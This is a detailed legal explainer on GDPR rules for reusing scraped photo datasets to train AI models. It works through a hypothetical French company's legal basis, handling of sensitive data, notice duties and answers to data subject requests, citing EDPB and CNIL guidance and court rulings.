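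A single company laboratory may have to follow both sets of rules. If its researchers publish a study of how image models describe photos of disabled people, the study may count as research. Using the same photos in a paid product is a separate purpose, even if the same staff do the work on the same computers.

### Why consent rarely works

Of the six legal bases, only consent and legitimate interest could work for a private reuser such as the French company. The people in the photos have no contract with the company, no law obliges it to train a model, and the training isn't needed to protect anyone's life. The university may be able to rely on its public task of carrying out research, but the company has no such task.

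Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people must be able to withdraw it. The EDPB considers that consent would "most probably not" be available for scraped data, because the developer has no direct relationship with the people concerned and usually cannot identify them all. Some do not know their data is online.

The EDPB rejects the argument, sometimes made by developers, that people who publish a photo accept how it is later used. Putting data on an open web page is not consent to scraping for a particular purpose, and neither is the lack of a robots.txt file. Consent is still a realistic ground for data that a developer or its supplier collects directly, such as recordings from paid volunteers.

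Sometimes consent is the only realistic basis. The CNIL's *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* (2026) gives the example of an online coaching platform that wants to fine-tune a chatbot on conversations between clients and coaches. Clients expect those conversations to be confidential and may have discussed sensitive matters, so the platform has to ask for their consent.

### Legitimate interest in three steps

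Article 6(1)(f) allows processing that is necessary for a legitimate interest, unless the interests or rights of the people in the data override it. Suppose the French company is fine-tuning its model so that it can sell an app that describes pictures aloud to blind people.

The company first has to name its interest, which is the wider benefit it seeks beyond the immediate purpose of fine-tuning the model. Here, that interest is selling a better app and making pictures accessible. The EDPB accepts an interest that is lawful, clearly articulated, and real and present. Its examples for AI include a conversational assistant and a fraud detector. The Court of Justice confirmed in *Tennisbond* (C-621/22) in October 2024 that a commercial interest can qualify. The CNIL would refuse an interest in a system that is unrelated to the organisation's activities or that nobody could lawfully deploy.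 A developer that does not yet know how customers will use a general-purpose model should at least state whether its aim is commercial, public or scientific, and whether the model is for internal or external use.

Few serious projects fail at this step, but a vague description of the interest weakens the case in the later balancing test. The CNIL gives more weight to a precisely defined interest and warns that "providing new services to its users" is less likely to prevail.

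Next, the processing must serve the interest, and there must be no equally effective way that intrudes less. For scraped data, the EDPB points to narrower collection criteria, pseudonymised data and synthetic data. The French company could fine-tune one version of its model on a small sample of clear photos and another on the same photos with blurred faces. If both versions describe pictures equally well, the clear faces are unnecessary and the company has to blur or remove them. If the version trained on blurred faces cannot tell a smiling child from a crying one, the company has evidence that it needs some clear faces, but probably not all 300,000.

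Most of the assessment consists of weighing the company's interests against those of the people whose data it reuses. On the company's side, the CNIL counts profit as well as benefits to users and society, such as a speech recognition system that makes services accessible to disabled people. An app for blind people would carry similar weight, and much more than an app that adds moustaches to strangers' faces.

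The interests of the people in the photos weigh against the reuse. Among these interests, the EDPB includes their wish to control their own data, the possibility that mass collection makes people censor themselves online, and the risk of deepfakes. It gives more weight to private data, such as locations, and to data about children. It also considers the volume of data and how hard it is to remove someone's data from a model after training.

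People's reasonable expectations matter on both sides. A privacy notice does not by itself create an expectation, since a controller could then make anything expected by announcing it. The EDPB looks at the type of website, how public the data was, any barriers against scraping, and who the people are. The CNIL is stricter about barriers and considers that a collection cannot fall within people's expectations if the controller did not exclude websites whose operators object through robots.txt or CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors. In the EDPB's general discussion, ignoring such barriers only makes an expectation less likely.

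### How far the EDPB's examples help

Four examples in the EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping show how these considerations may work out.

| Example | Facts | The EDPB's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Someone uploads their data to an open content-sharing platform, which does not prohibit scraping and tells users that it may happen | They can reasonably expect scraping for AI development |
| 5 | The platform uses robots.txt and CAPTCHAs, and states that it does not allow AI development with its users' data | They cannot reasonably expect it |
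| 6 | A company gathers many public voice recordings to build and sell a voice generator, without additional measures to protect the data or prevent malicious reuse | It cannot rely on legitimate interest |
| 7 | A developer of a text generator uses only open sources that people manifestly made public, respects copyright objections, limits memorisation and harmful output, helps people use their rights and names its sources | The balancing test is generally met |

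Examples 4 and 5 settle only what people could expect, so a developer in the position of Example 4 still has to complete the rest of the balancing test. The French company also has to find out which of the two platforms the photo-sharing site resembled when the university scraped it. The site's rules at that time affect what users could expect, even though the company did not do the scraping itself.

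Example 4 only partly fits the photos, because it concerns people who upload their own data. Many of the 300,000 identifiable faces probably belong to friends, relatives and passers-by who never used the site or saw its warning, so the company cannot assume that they expected this reuse.

Most projects will fall somewhere between Examples 6 and 7, because the voice developer in Example 6 took no extra precautions and the text developer in Example 7 took nearly every one available. Neither example deals with images. Faces, like voices, can be imitated to deceive people, so the French company starts closer to Example 6 and has to take extra precautions to move towards Example 7.

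### Which safeguards count as extra

If the balance goes against the company, it can add mitigating measures and weigh the interests again. Both regulators warn against counting steps that the GDPR already requires. As a simple test, a measure should not count if the company would break the law by leaving it out.

The company already has a duty to secure the server and, under the data minimisation principle, to delete passports that the model does not need. Blurring faces is also a duty if the model works as well without them, but it is an extra safeguard if the company gives up some quality to do it.

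The EDPB's list does not always keep to this distinction. It includes deleting unnecessary data as soon as possible, which minimisation requires anyway. Other items clearly go further:

- leaving out pages that are visible only after logging in, and open pages whose accessibility people could not reasonably have known about;
- letting people object in advance and without conditions, although the ordinary right to object has some;
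- keeping an opt-out list that people can join before collection;
- publishing an updated list of the scraped websites as widely as possible;
- reducing the risk that the model memorises and repeats its training data.

The photos have already been collected, so the French company cannot offer people a choice beforehand. It can still announce the project, wait three months before training, and remove the photos of anyone who writes in, without asking for reasons. These steps offer some protection, but few people in the photos are likely to see the announcement. The company should therefore give more weight in its assessment to protections that do not depend on people seeing it, such as blurring.

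### The Cologne ruling on Meta

On 23 May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne applied the three steps to Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram (15 UKl 2/25). Meta had announced that it would soon begin training AI on content that adult users in the EU had made public. The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia sought an interim injunction, which the court refused after a summary examination.

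The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in developing its AI. It found no less intrusive method that would work equally well, since the training needed large amounts of data that Meta could not completely anonymise. It acknowledged that the posts could contain sensitive data and information about minors and third parties, but found that Meta had reduced the intrusion considerably. Meta used only public content, which search engines could also find. It had announced its plans in 2024 and informed users through its apps, and users could object or make their posts private. According to the court, the training data also contained no unique identifiers such as users' names, email addresses or postal addresses.

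The ruling helps developers because the court accepted legitimate interest as a ground for training on a very large scale. Its authority is limited because the court decided in urgent proceedings, without a full hearing of evidence and without asking the Court of Justice how to interpret the GDPR. The reasoning about expectations is also open to criticism. An announcement in 2024 is weak evidence of what somebody expected when they posted a photo in 2012, and a person without an account may appear in other people's posts without hearing of Meta's plans.

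A reuser is in a weaker position than Meta was. Meta could contact its users and give them a button to object, while the French company has no accounts for the people in its dataset and probably no addresses. It can rely on the ruling only if it replaces those safeguards with others that work for people who are not its users.

In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein rejected a similar application by the Dutch foundation SOMI against Meta (6 UKl 3/25). It found no urgency, so it did not have to decide whether the training was lawful.

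### Sensitive data that nobody meant to collect

A controller relying on legitimate interest, however strong, also needs an exception in Article 9(2) to use special categories of data, and none of those exceptions resembles legitimate interest. Photos make this difficult because a caption about chemotherapy or a picture taken at a place of worship may reveal protected information. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that Article 9 also covers data that reveals sexual orientation indirectly (C-184/20). But under recital 51, a portrait is biometric data only when someone processes it by specific technical means that allow unique identification or authentication, as a face recognition company does.

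Article 9(2)(e) permits the use of data that people have manifestly made public themselves. It may cover a diagnosis that a man includes in the caption of his own selfie, but it does not cover his sister's diagnosis if he posts it.

Developers therefore look to *GC and Others* (C-136/17), decided in September 2019. People had asked Google to remove search results that led to sensitive information about them. The Court held that Article 9's prohibition applies to search engines, but only within their operators' "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, an operator must check a link when the person concerned asks, but does not have to examine the whole web in advance.

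The EDPB proposes to let AI developers borrow this reasoning for sensitive data that they collect incidentally while scraping. It emphasises that this is no general exemption, and sets four conditions:

1. The processing has relevant similarities to that of a search engine.
2. The sensitive data is incidental and residual, and the controller did not intend to process any.
3. It is difficult or impossible to establish whether and how far the processing includes such data, and so to prevent its collection.
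4. The controller takes measures, within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities, to prevent the sensitive data from spreading.

The measures cover the whole life of the system. Before collection, the developer filters out sensitive data and excludes websites that structurally contain it, and afterwards it deletes any it still finds. During development, it tests whether anyone can extract sensitive data from the model and adds output filters. Once the system is running, the developer constantly monitors the output and blocks any sensitive data that appears. The developer must be able to prove that it meets the conditions and that the measures work.

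The comparison with a search engine is the least settled part of the proposal. Search engines and AI developers both gather huge numbers of pages automatically, without looking for anyone in particular. But a search engine leads users to pages that others published, while a developer copies those pages to build its own product. The EDPB does not explain which similarities are relevant enough for the comparison to hold.

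The French company also has a problem with the third condition, because its 2 million photos are on its own server, where it can search them before training starts. It can invoke the search-engine reasoning only for what a serious search misses, such as a medical bracelet in the corner of a street scene.

The Cologne court also relied on *GC and Others*, but read it more favourably to the developer. It considered that Article 9 restricts the use of third parties' sensitive data in the posts only once someone asks for its removal. The EDPB's draft requires filters and deletion even without a request. A developer that simply waited for complaints could cite the German court's reasoning, but would be in a poor position in an investigation because its approach would conflict with the regulators' draft.

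### Fine-tuning and republication need separate assessments

The French company plans two main operations with different risks, so it should assess each separately. Its case for fine-tuning is defensible if the photo-sharing site permitted scraping and the company blurs faces the model does not need, removes sensitive captions and limits memorisation. It should write the assessment before training. If the site prohibited scraping, the case is much weaker, and in the CNIL's view the use falls outside people's expectations.

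Republishing the cleaned photos is harder to justify. Other developers would benefit, and the CNIL counts openness in a developer's favour when it releases a model with sufficient safeguards. But the company cannot control what strangers do with a public dataset. The CNIL notes that people could not expect their data to help build an open image model that somebody then uses to sort people by sexual orientation. A public collection of clear faces would make such misuse even easier. The company might reasonably conclude that it can train the model but should publish only images without people, or give selected researchers access under a licence. If it had not planned and announced the publication when it downloaded the photos, it must also run the compatibility test.

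### What the Digital Omnibus would change

EU legislators are discussing whether to add provisions on AI training to the GDPR. Their proposals are not law as of December 2026, so reusers still have to meet the requirements described above.

The European Commission presented the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws, in November 2025. According to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, the two main GDPR provisions for developers are a new Article 88c, which would confirm that they can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, and a new Article 9(2)(k), which would permit some processing of sensitive data that ends up in training sets. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* reports that the balancing test would remain and that people would have an unconditional right to object. The Commission also wanted to change the definition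 of personal data.

The member states changed their position in the Council during 2026. Their April draft opposed Article 88c, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported. *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* (Tar and Newman, 2026) reported that the wording on legitimate interest was back by 21 May. The Council of the EU announced its final negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026).

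Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, sets out what the Council changed:

| Subject | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 88c confirms legitimate interest for AI | Article 88bis does the same |
| Right to object | Unconditional | The existing right in Article 21, whatever the legal basis |
| Sensitive data in training sets | A new exception for residual data | Only incidental and residual data; the developer deletes what it finds or, if that is technically impossible, keeps it out of outputs and away from third parties |
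| Definition of personal data | Narrower | Unchanged, but a new Article 25a covers pseudonymised data |

Under Article 25a, pseudonymised data would not be personal for a third party that cannot identify the people it describes. That is close to what the Court decided in *EDPS v SRB*. The GDPR would always apply to a processor.

Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The vote concerned the whole package, and Germany's complaints were mainly about trade secrets and cookie rules. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and only then can negotiations between the institutions begin. Parliament's two lead negotiators had more than 1,500 amendments to work through and disagree sharply, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). Marina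 Kaljurand, a social democrat, rejects compromises on data protection, while Aura Salla, of the centre-right, argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data.

Supporters cite legal certainty as the main benefit. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, welcomes a written rule in *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) because doubts about legitimate interest have held back European developers. However, it warns that other parts of the package could create new uncertainty. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that Thomas Byrne, an Irish minister, expects lower compliance costs and more innovation.

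Addleshaw Goddard reports that the EDPB and the EDPS consider the provision on legitimate interest unnecessary because the EDPB has already confirmed that developers can use this basis. Their objection also weakens the argument that the provision would give developers legal certainty. Developers are mostly unsure how the balancing test will come out in their own case, and the provision would not remove that uncertainty because it keeps the test.

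In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb objects much more strongly, calling the Council's text a "digital expropriation" that would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful, including decades-old chats and data about people who never used the company's services. It adds that the safeguards mention only Articles 21 and 24, which apply anyway. This second point is a good one, and on the right to object the Council offers people less than the Commission did. The claim of automatic lawfulness is harder to accept if, as Cornelißen reads the text, controllers still have to balance the interests. Gianclaudio Malgieri of Leiden University makes a more cautious version of the argument, fearing that presuming AI development to be a legitimate interest would bypass the case-by-case assessment (Universiteit Leiden, 2025). That could happen in practice even if the law still requires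 the test.

Critics also disagree about the Commission's unconditional opt-out. Lokke Moerel, a lawyer writing in the IAPP's *EU Digital Omnibus amendments to GDPR to facilitate AI training*, finds the opt-out sensible for a company that trains on its own users' content. For scraped data, she argues that it would require a global opt-out database, which she considers impossible and undesirable. It would also leave people who forget to opt out unprotected. Her objection applies to the French company, which cannot offer a useful opt-out to people it does not know.

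The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025) warned that the Commission's exception for sensitive data would let developers decide how much effort to spend on removing such data. It feared that this would give them less reason to develop techniques for making models forget data. The Council's stricter wording partly addresses these concerns, but its effect would depend largely on who decides what is technically impossible.

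Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, is more concerned about the proposed change to the definition of personal data. According to Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026), he welcomes its withdrawal but warns that attempts to revive it continue. He believes that adopting it would fundamentally undermine data protection and violate the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The change could matter more to reusers than Article 88bis, because a narrower definition would take some datasets outside the GDPR, and developers would then need no legal basis for them.

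## Telling people that their data is being used

A controller must tell people what it does with their data even when it has a legal basis for using it. The French company has to inform the people in the university's photos, although it has never dealt with them and does not know most of their names. Article 12 of the GDPR sets the form of the information. Article 13 applies when a controller collects data from the person concerned, as a developer does when it films paid volunteers. Article 14 applies when the controller obtains the data elsewhere, as a reuser does when it buys, downloads or scrapes data.

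Article 14 also covers data that the controller generates itself, as the Court of Justice held in November 2024 (C-169/23). The CNIL's *Informing data subjects* (2026) applies this to AI training. If the labelling firm tags a portrait "woman, about 70, smiling", the company has new data about her, and its notice should mention such tags.

The choice of article matters because only Article 14 has an exception for disproportionate effort. A streaming platform that wants to train a model on its customers' viewing history cannot use the number of customers as a reason not to tell them. The CNIL expects a controller that still holds its customers' email addresses to write to them individually.

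### What the notice must contain

Under both articles, an organisation that trains on personal data has to provide:

- its identity and contact details, and those of its data protection officer if it has one;
- the purpose and legal basis, including the specific interest if it relies on legitimate interest;
- the recipients or categories of recipients, and any transfers outside the EU;
- how long it will keep the data, or how it will decide this;
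- people's rights, such as access, erasure and objection;
- the right to complain to a supervisory authority.

Article 14 also requires organisations to disclose the categories of data and their source, because people who did not supply the data cannot be expected to know these details. Articles 13 and 14 both require information about any automated decisions covered by Article 22. Training a model to describe pictures does not involve such decisions.

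Article 12 requires the information to be concise, easy to find and in plain language. The CNIL recommends putting the controller's identity, the purpose and people's rights first, with the details on a second level. A company whose privacy page also covers customers and website visitors should make clear which part concerns people whose data is used for training. The CNIL accepts a notice inside a technical document, such as a model card, if it stands out. A separate web page is safer, because few people checking whether their data was used would think to open a model card.

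### When people must receive it

Under Article 13, a controller must give people the information when it collects their data. Article 14(3) gives a reuser a reasonable period, up to one month, after it obtains the data. If the reuser contacts the people concerned or discloses their data to another recipient before that period ends, it must inform them by the first contact or disclosure.

The French company may not get the one-month period for giving notice. Processors count as recipients, so the notice has to be ready before the labelling firm receives any photos. If the company downloads the dataset straight to its rented computers in Oregon, the provider of those computers receives the photos immediately. The trial sample of 3,000 photos also contains personal data, so the company should write the notice before downloading the sample.

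When the data is particularly sensitive for the people concerned, the CNIL advises leaving a reasonable time between notifying them and starting training, because people can exercise their rights more easily over a dataset than over a trained model. A reuser that later decides to use the data for a new purpose must tell people before doing so.

### Impossible or disproportionate effort

A reuser does not have to inform people who already have all the information. The CNIL encourages reusers to have the source controller provide it, as that controller may still be in contact with the people. In the CNIL's example, an online education service tells its customers that a named company will use their data to develop an AI system for teachers, and refers them to that company's notice. Referring only to "partners" would not be enough, because people need the full information about the reuser's processing.

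Reusers of public datasets more often rely on Article 14(5)(b), which applies if informing people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The provision mentions archiving, research and statistics in particular. In its draft guidelines on web scraping, the EDPB accepts that other controllers can use the exception, but not routinely. Its earlier ChatGPT taskforce also accepted that the exception might cover scraped data, according to Mondaq's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*.

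The controller has to weigh the effort of informing people against the effect on them if it does not. The EDPB considers the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards. In assessing effort, the CNIL also considers the cost of communication and the lack of reliable contact details, such as when addresses are more than ten years old. In assessing the effect on people, it considers how directly the data identifies them and how sensitive it is. The controller must document the result.

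Having data on a large number of people does not by itself excuse a controller from notifying them individually. A company with 5 million working email addresses, for example, can write to all of them at little cost. But a controller that doesn't need to identify people does not have to find out who they are just to send them a notice. For comments that identify their authors only indirectly, the CNIL considers general information on a website sufficient in most cases. For directly identifying data, it wants a case-by-case assessment, including whether the reuser could find contact details or use the original website's messaging system.

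Under the EDPB's draft, the controller does this weighing for the dataset as a whole, not for each piece of data. That makes the test workable for 2 million photos, but it could excuse a company from contacting people it could easily reach. Suppose 40 captions include an email address. Writing to those 40 people would take an afternoon, even if informing everyone else is impossible. The draft does not cover this case. The company should either write to those people or delete their photos if it does not need them.

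A controller that relies on the exception must still protect people's rights and interests, and it must always make the information public. Depending on the circumstances, the EDPB also suggests publishing the DPIA, pseudonymising the data, collecting less data and storing it for a shorter time.

### Two examples from the EDPB's draft

The draft contains one case in which a public notice is enough and one in which it is not. The photos fall between them.

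| | Example 2 | Example 3 | The French company's photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Possibly millions, on social media and forums | 5,000 members of a closed group | People in at least 300,000 photos |
| Age of the data | Up to 20 years | The last two years | Depends on the albums |
| Identifiers | No direct ones | Full names, email addresses and participant IDs | Clear faces, and names in some captions |
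| Means of contact | None | Yes | None for most people; possibly the uploaders' account names |
| Result | Public notice | Individual notice | Not covered by either example |

The developer in EDPB Example 2 also excludes pages where people are directly identifiable. The French company has not done this, and the Board counts pictures as directly identifying data, so the company cannot simply cite this example. Blurring the faces would bring its case closer to the example. In Example 3, the developer wants to fine-tune a text model on a group's specialist jargon and has the members' addresses. Informing all 5,000 members is therefore proportionate, though it would not by itself make the scraping lawful.

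Photos of faces don't include contact details, so the company can probably rely on a public notice to inform the people in them. It has a weaker case for relying on a notice to inform the photographers if the dataset includes their account names and the photo-sharing site lets members message each other. The company should find out whether the site would let it message the photographers or would message them on its behalf. If neither is possible, the company should record why.

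### Naming the sources

The source information should help people work out whether they are likely to be in the data, and a description such as "publicly available images" is too vague to help much. A reuser of a single dataset can name it and link to it. The CNIL's model wording for a photo dataset gives the number of images, the social network they came from, the years of publication and the fact that they were under an open licence.

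The EDPB recommends that a reuser of scraped data also give people a way to contact the source controller, preferably a link to its website with a short explanation of how that controller collected the data. The CNIL recommends providing the source controller's contact details at least for the datasets that pose the greatest risk. These details are useful because if someone asks only the reuser to delete a photo, it will remain in the source controller's copy.

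The two regulators differ on datasets with very many sources. The CNIL generally accepts categories, such as national news sites or discussion forums on health, or the names of a few main sources. Under the EDPB's stricter draft, if a complete list is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, the controller should list as many sources as it can, describe the types it has left out and give its reasons. A reuser of a collection like CommonPool would find it hard to justify listing only categories, because it received the dataset as a table of links and can extract the domain names automatically. If the reuser fetches the images with a crawler, the notice should also include the crawler's characteristics.

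Both regulators consider giving full web addresses and collection dates good practice, and the EDPB would like the addresses to be searchable. But a public list of links to photos of people would lead every visitor to the pictures. The company could instead offer a form where people enter the address of a photo or album and learn whether the dataset includes it.

The notice may also have to cover the existing model that the company fine-tunes. If that model has memorised personal data and is subject to the GDPR, the CNIL expects the company to inform people about the memorised data and recommends explaining the risk of extraction and how to report it.

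### The AI Act's summary of training content

Article 53 of the AI Act, the EU's separate law on AI systems, requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's AI Office published a template for this summary in July 2025, in which providers list their main datasets and describe their other sources.

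The summary can supply much of the source information for a GDPR notice, but the CNIL says providers must add the rest of the required information. A list of datasets does not include the provider's legal basis, how long it keeps people's photos or where they can send an objection. The timing also differs, because the summary accompanies a model that a provider puts on the market, whereas an Article 14 notice is due within a month of obtaining the data, possibly long before any model exists. Many reusers do not provide a general-purpose model, so they have no summary to publish under Article 53. A hospital that trains a small model to sort X-rays, for example, still has duties under Articles 12 to 14.

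### Ireland's review of AI supervision

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2026) is the lead regulator for many large technology companies because their European headquarters are there. On 25 September 2026 it published a review of its work with controllers on about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. The companies included Google, Meta, OpenAI, TikTok and Airbnb. Linkomies reports in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* that AI accounted for 25 per cent of the regulator's engagement with controllers, and that 79 per cent of that AI work concerned generative AI.

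Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, reports that 72 per cent of the supervision staff's "decisions" involved transparency, but the word "decisions" is misleading. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes this supervision as voluntary and distinct from formal inquiries, and its statistics concern issues cited in recommendations, so the 72 per cent is not a rate of proven breaches. Some companies had withheld information for reasons they believed legitimate, for example because fraudsters who knew how a detection system worked might evade it.

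The figure shows how often well-resourced companies needed advice on informing people before a launch. It is weaker evidence about small organisations that download datasets, because the review did not sample them, but the regulator's criticisms still apply to them. Woollacott reports that the regulator objected to notices that are hard to find, are not directed at users, or belong to features people do not use.

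It also told controllers that informing people after the processing does not make up for failing to inform them beforehand. Taken literally, this conflicts with Article 14(3), since storing a downloaded file is already processing and the reuser may have up to a month to give notice. The statement fits Article 13 better, which covers data collected directly from the people concerned, and many of the supervised companies collect data from their own users. A reuser avoids the problem by publishing its notice before it downloads anything.

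### Italy's sanction against OpenAI

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily restricted OpenAI's processing of Italians' data in ChatGPT. It lifted the restriction in April on conditions set out in its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). OpenAI had to publish a notice telling users and non-users about training, and give both a way to object. By 15 May it also had to run an information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online, after agreeing the content with the Garante.

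OpenAI posted a notice on its website. For the campaign, it arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer, advertised in the print editions of *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*, and set up a web page. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not agreed any of this with it beforehand, and asked for a campaign that could reach the people whose data OpenAI had probably used. OpenAI then proposed radio and television messages. In June the Garante replied that the newspaper and television plans fell below its expectations and were unlikely to reach the intended public.

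In November 2024 Italy's Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month media campaign. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) called it the first fine for generative AI under the GDPR. The alleged breaches included privacy policy shortcomings under Articles 12 and 13, failure to identify a legal basis for training, and failure to carry out the 2023 campaign.

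The Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court of first instance in Rome, annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop, the authority in the country where a company has its main or only EU establishment leads cross-border cases. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such an establishment on 15 February 2024, while the Italian case was still pending. The court held that the Garante should then have transferred the case to Ireland, even for breaches that had ended before that date.

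This was the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, and the court did not consider the others, as ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* explains. The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, quoted in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, stress that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. OpenAI's sixth ground cited Article 14(5), so the case might have tested how far the exception covers training data. Developers cannot treat the annulment as approval of OpenAI's notices, and regulators can no longer rely on the fine as a precedent.

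### Does a website notice reach anyone?

Almost nobody in the data is likely to read the public notice. Somebody photographed at a wedding in 2014 has no reason to visit the website of a French software company. The people most likely to find the notice already suspect that the company has their photo, so they need it least. The Garante evidently shared this concern, since it ordered a media campaign in addition to OpenAI's website notice.

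The company would have to identify the people in the photos before it could write to them, perhaps with face recognition, which would intrude on them far more than leaving them uninformed. A national campaign made some sense for ChatGPT because its training data included data about a large part of the public. A campaign about 300,000 faces from unknown countries would mostly reach people who are not in the photos. The Garante doubted that even OpenAI's advertisements would work.

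The notice can still help people who never read it, because journalists, privacy groups and regulators can use it to find out who holds the dataset and challenge the company's use of it. The company can also make the people concerned more likely to see the notice by asking the university to link to it from the dataset's download page and asking the photo-sharing site to tell its members.

As the criticism says, a website notice reaches few people, so the company should give it little weight in its balancing test and rely more on safeguards such as blurring. For some data, even those safeguards will not be enough. Several technology companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could access, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026). The regulator pointed out that people who write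 to a user of such an agent probably do not know about it. It considered the training itself unlawful and did not ask for a better notice. By 4 December, the companies had committed not to go ahead.

### A notice for the photo example

The French company could publish a page called "Are you in our training photos?", with the company's name, its purpose for using the photos and the right to object at the top. The main lines might read as follows, with square brackets marking the details for the company to fill in.

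| Subject | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Who we are | [Company, address, email, data protection officer] |
| What we are doing | We are training software that describes pictures aloud to blind people. Some of the photos we use show people. |
| Where the photos came from | We downloaded a dataset of 2 million captioned photos from [university, link, privacy contact]. The university collected them from public albums on [website] between [dates]. |
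| What data we use | We use photos, captions and tags that describe what a photo shows. We delete the location data, identity documents and health information we find, and blur faces that the software does not need. |
| Our legal basis | We rely on our legitimate interest in making pictures accessible and selling a better app. [Link to a summary of the assessment] |
| Who receives the photos | [Labelling firm] tags them for us, and [provider] stores them in the United States. [Transfer safeguards and how to obtain a copy] |
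| How long we keep them | We will delete our copy [number] months after training ends. |
| Your rights | You can ask for access, correction, deletion or restriction, and you can object. If you write before [date], we will remove photos of you before training starts, and you need not give a reason. |
| How to find a photo | We do not know who the people in the photos are. Please send us the photo's web address or the name of the account that posted it. |
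| Complaints | You can complain to the CNIL or to the data protection authority where you live. |

If the company decides to publish a cleaned version of the dataset, it should add that plan and the expected recipients to the page before the release. It should also keep a dated copy of every version of the page, so it can prove what information was available when it downloaded the photos and when it began training.

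## Answering requests from people in a training dataset

Once the French company has published its notice, people in the university's photos may ask the company what data it holds about them or ask it to remove a photo. Articles 15 to 22 of the GDPR set out what they can demand. The CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024) treats requests about training data separately from requests about a trained model, because searching a folder of photos is much easier than finding one person in a model's parameters.

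### From arrival to reply

People can make a request orally or in writing, and they do not have to cite an article of the GDPR. "Please take my picture out of your AI" is a valid request, even if it is sent to the sales department. The CNIL expects controllers to name a contact and to have an internal procedure for handling and tracking requests. The controller should record when each request arrives, because the deadline runs from that date.

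The company then checks whether it is the controller of the processing that the request concerns. If someone complains that the university's download page shows their photo, the company cannot change that page, but it is still responsible for its own copy. If a labelling firm receives a request while acting as the company's processor, it should forward the request to the company, since their contract must require the firm to help with requests.

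Next, the company looks for the person's data and, if necessary, checks who is writing. Article 12(6) allows a controller to ask for proof of identity only if it has reasonable doubts. How much proof is reasonable depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Sending somebody's photos to an impostor would be a data breach, whereas deleting one photo at the wrong person's request would remove one training example out of 2 million. Demanding a passport from everyone who wants a photo removed would be excessive.

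The company also has to work out which right the person is using. Someone who writes "delete me" may be asking for erasure, objecting to the processing, or both. The company should not reject the message because it uses the wrong legal term.

A controller can refuse a request that is manifestly unfounded or excessive, but under Article 12(5) it must prove that the request is. The size of the dataset does not make a request about one photo excessive. Other exceptions depend on the right involved, on national law or on a research purpose.

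Under Article 12(3), the company must reply without undue delay and at most one month after receiving the request. It can take up to two further months if the complexity and number of requests make this necessary, but it must tell the person within the first month and explain the delay. The reply to a request received on 2 February is therefore due by 2 March, or by 2 May with a justified extension. If the company refuses the request, it must tell the person why within a month, and that they can complain to a supervisory authority or go to court.

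### When the reuser cannot find the person

Under Article 11, a controller that does not need to identify the people in its data does not have to keep or obtain extra information just to comply with the GDPR. If it can demonstrate that it cannot identify the person making a request, it must tell them so where possible, and Articles 15 to 20 no longer apply. Article 11 does not exclude the right to object in Article 21, but Article 12(2) lets a controller decline to act on an objection if it demonstrates that it cannot identify the person.

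The CNIL expects this to happen often with training data and gives two examples. An organisation that has to blur faces under the minimisation principle does not have to keep the clear versions so that people can find themselves later. An organisation also does not have to keep identifying data just in case people withdraw their consent, provided they knew this when they consented. For instance, volunteers who record their voices could agree that the developer will delete the list linking names to recordings.

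The exemption ends if the person supplies enough information for the controller to find them. The GDPR does not prescribe a form for this information, so it could be a username or an image. The CNIL recommends that controllers tell people in advance what information would help, for example where several people share a name.

To match a selfie, the company would have to run face recognition on all 300,000 identifiable faces, which would create biometric data about everyone else just to find one person. The CNIL warns that requests do not justify overly intrusive methods. If the person sends a copy of the photo in the dataset, the company can instead compare image fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from a whole picture that stay nearly the same when someone resizes it. The company's notice should therefore ask for that photo or its web address, and discourage people from sending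 new portraits.

### Does Article 11 leave the rights empty?

A developer could try to use Article 11 as a general excuse by downloading millions of photos, deleting the account names and telling everyone who writes that it cannot find them. People would then have to know about the dataset and supply the web address of a photo that may have disappeared years ago. The EDPB acknowledges in its draft on web scraping that people may find it difficult in practice to exercise their rights over scraped data.

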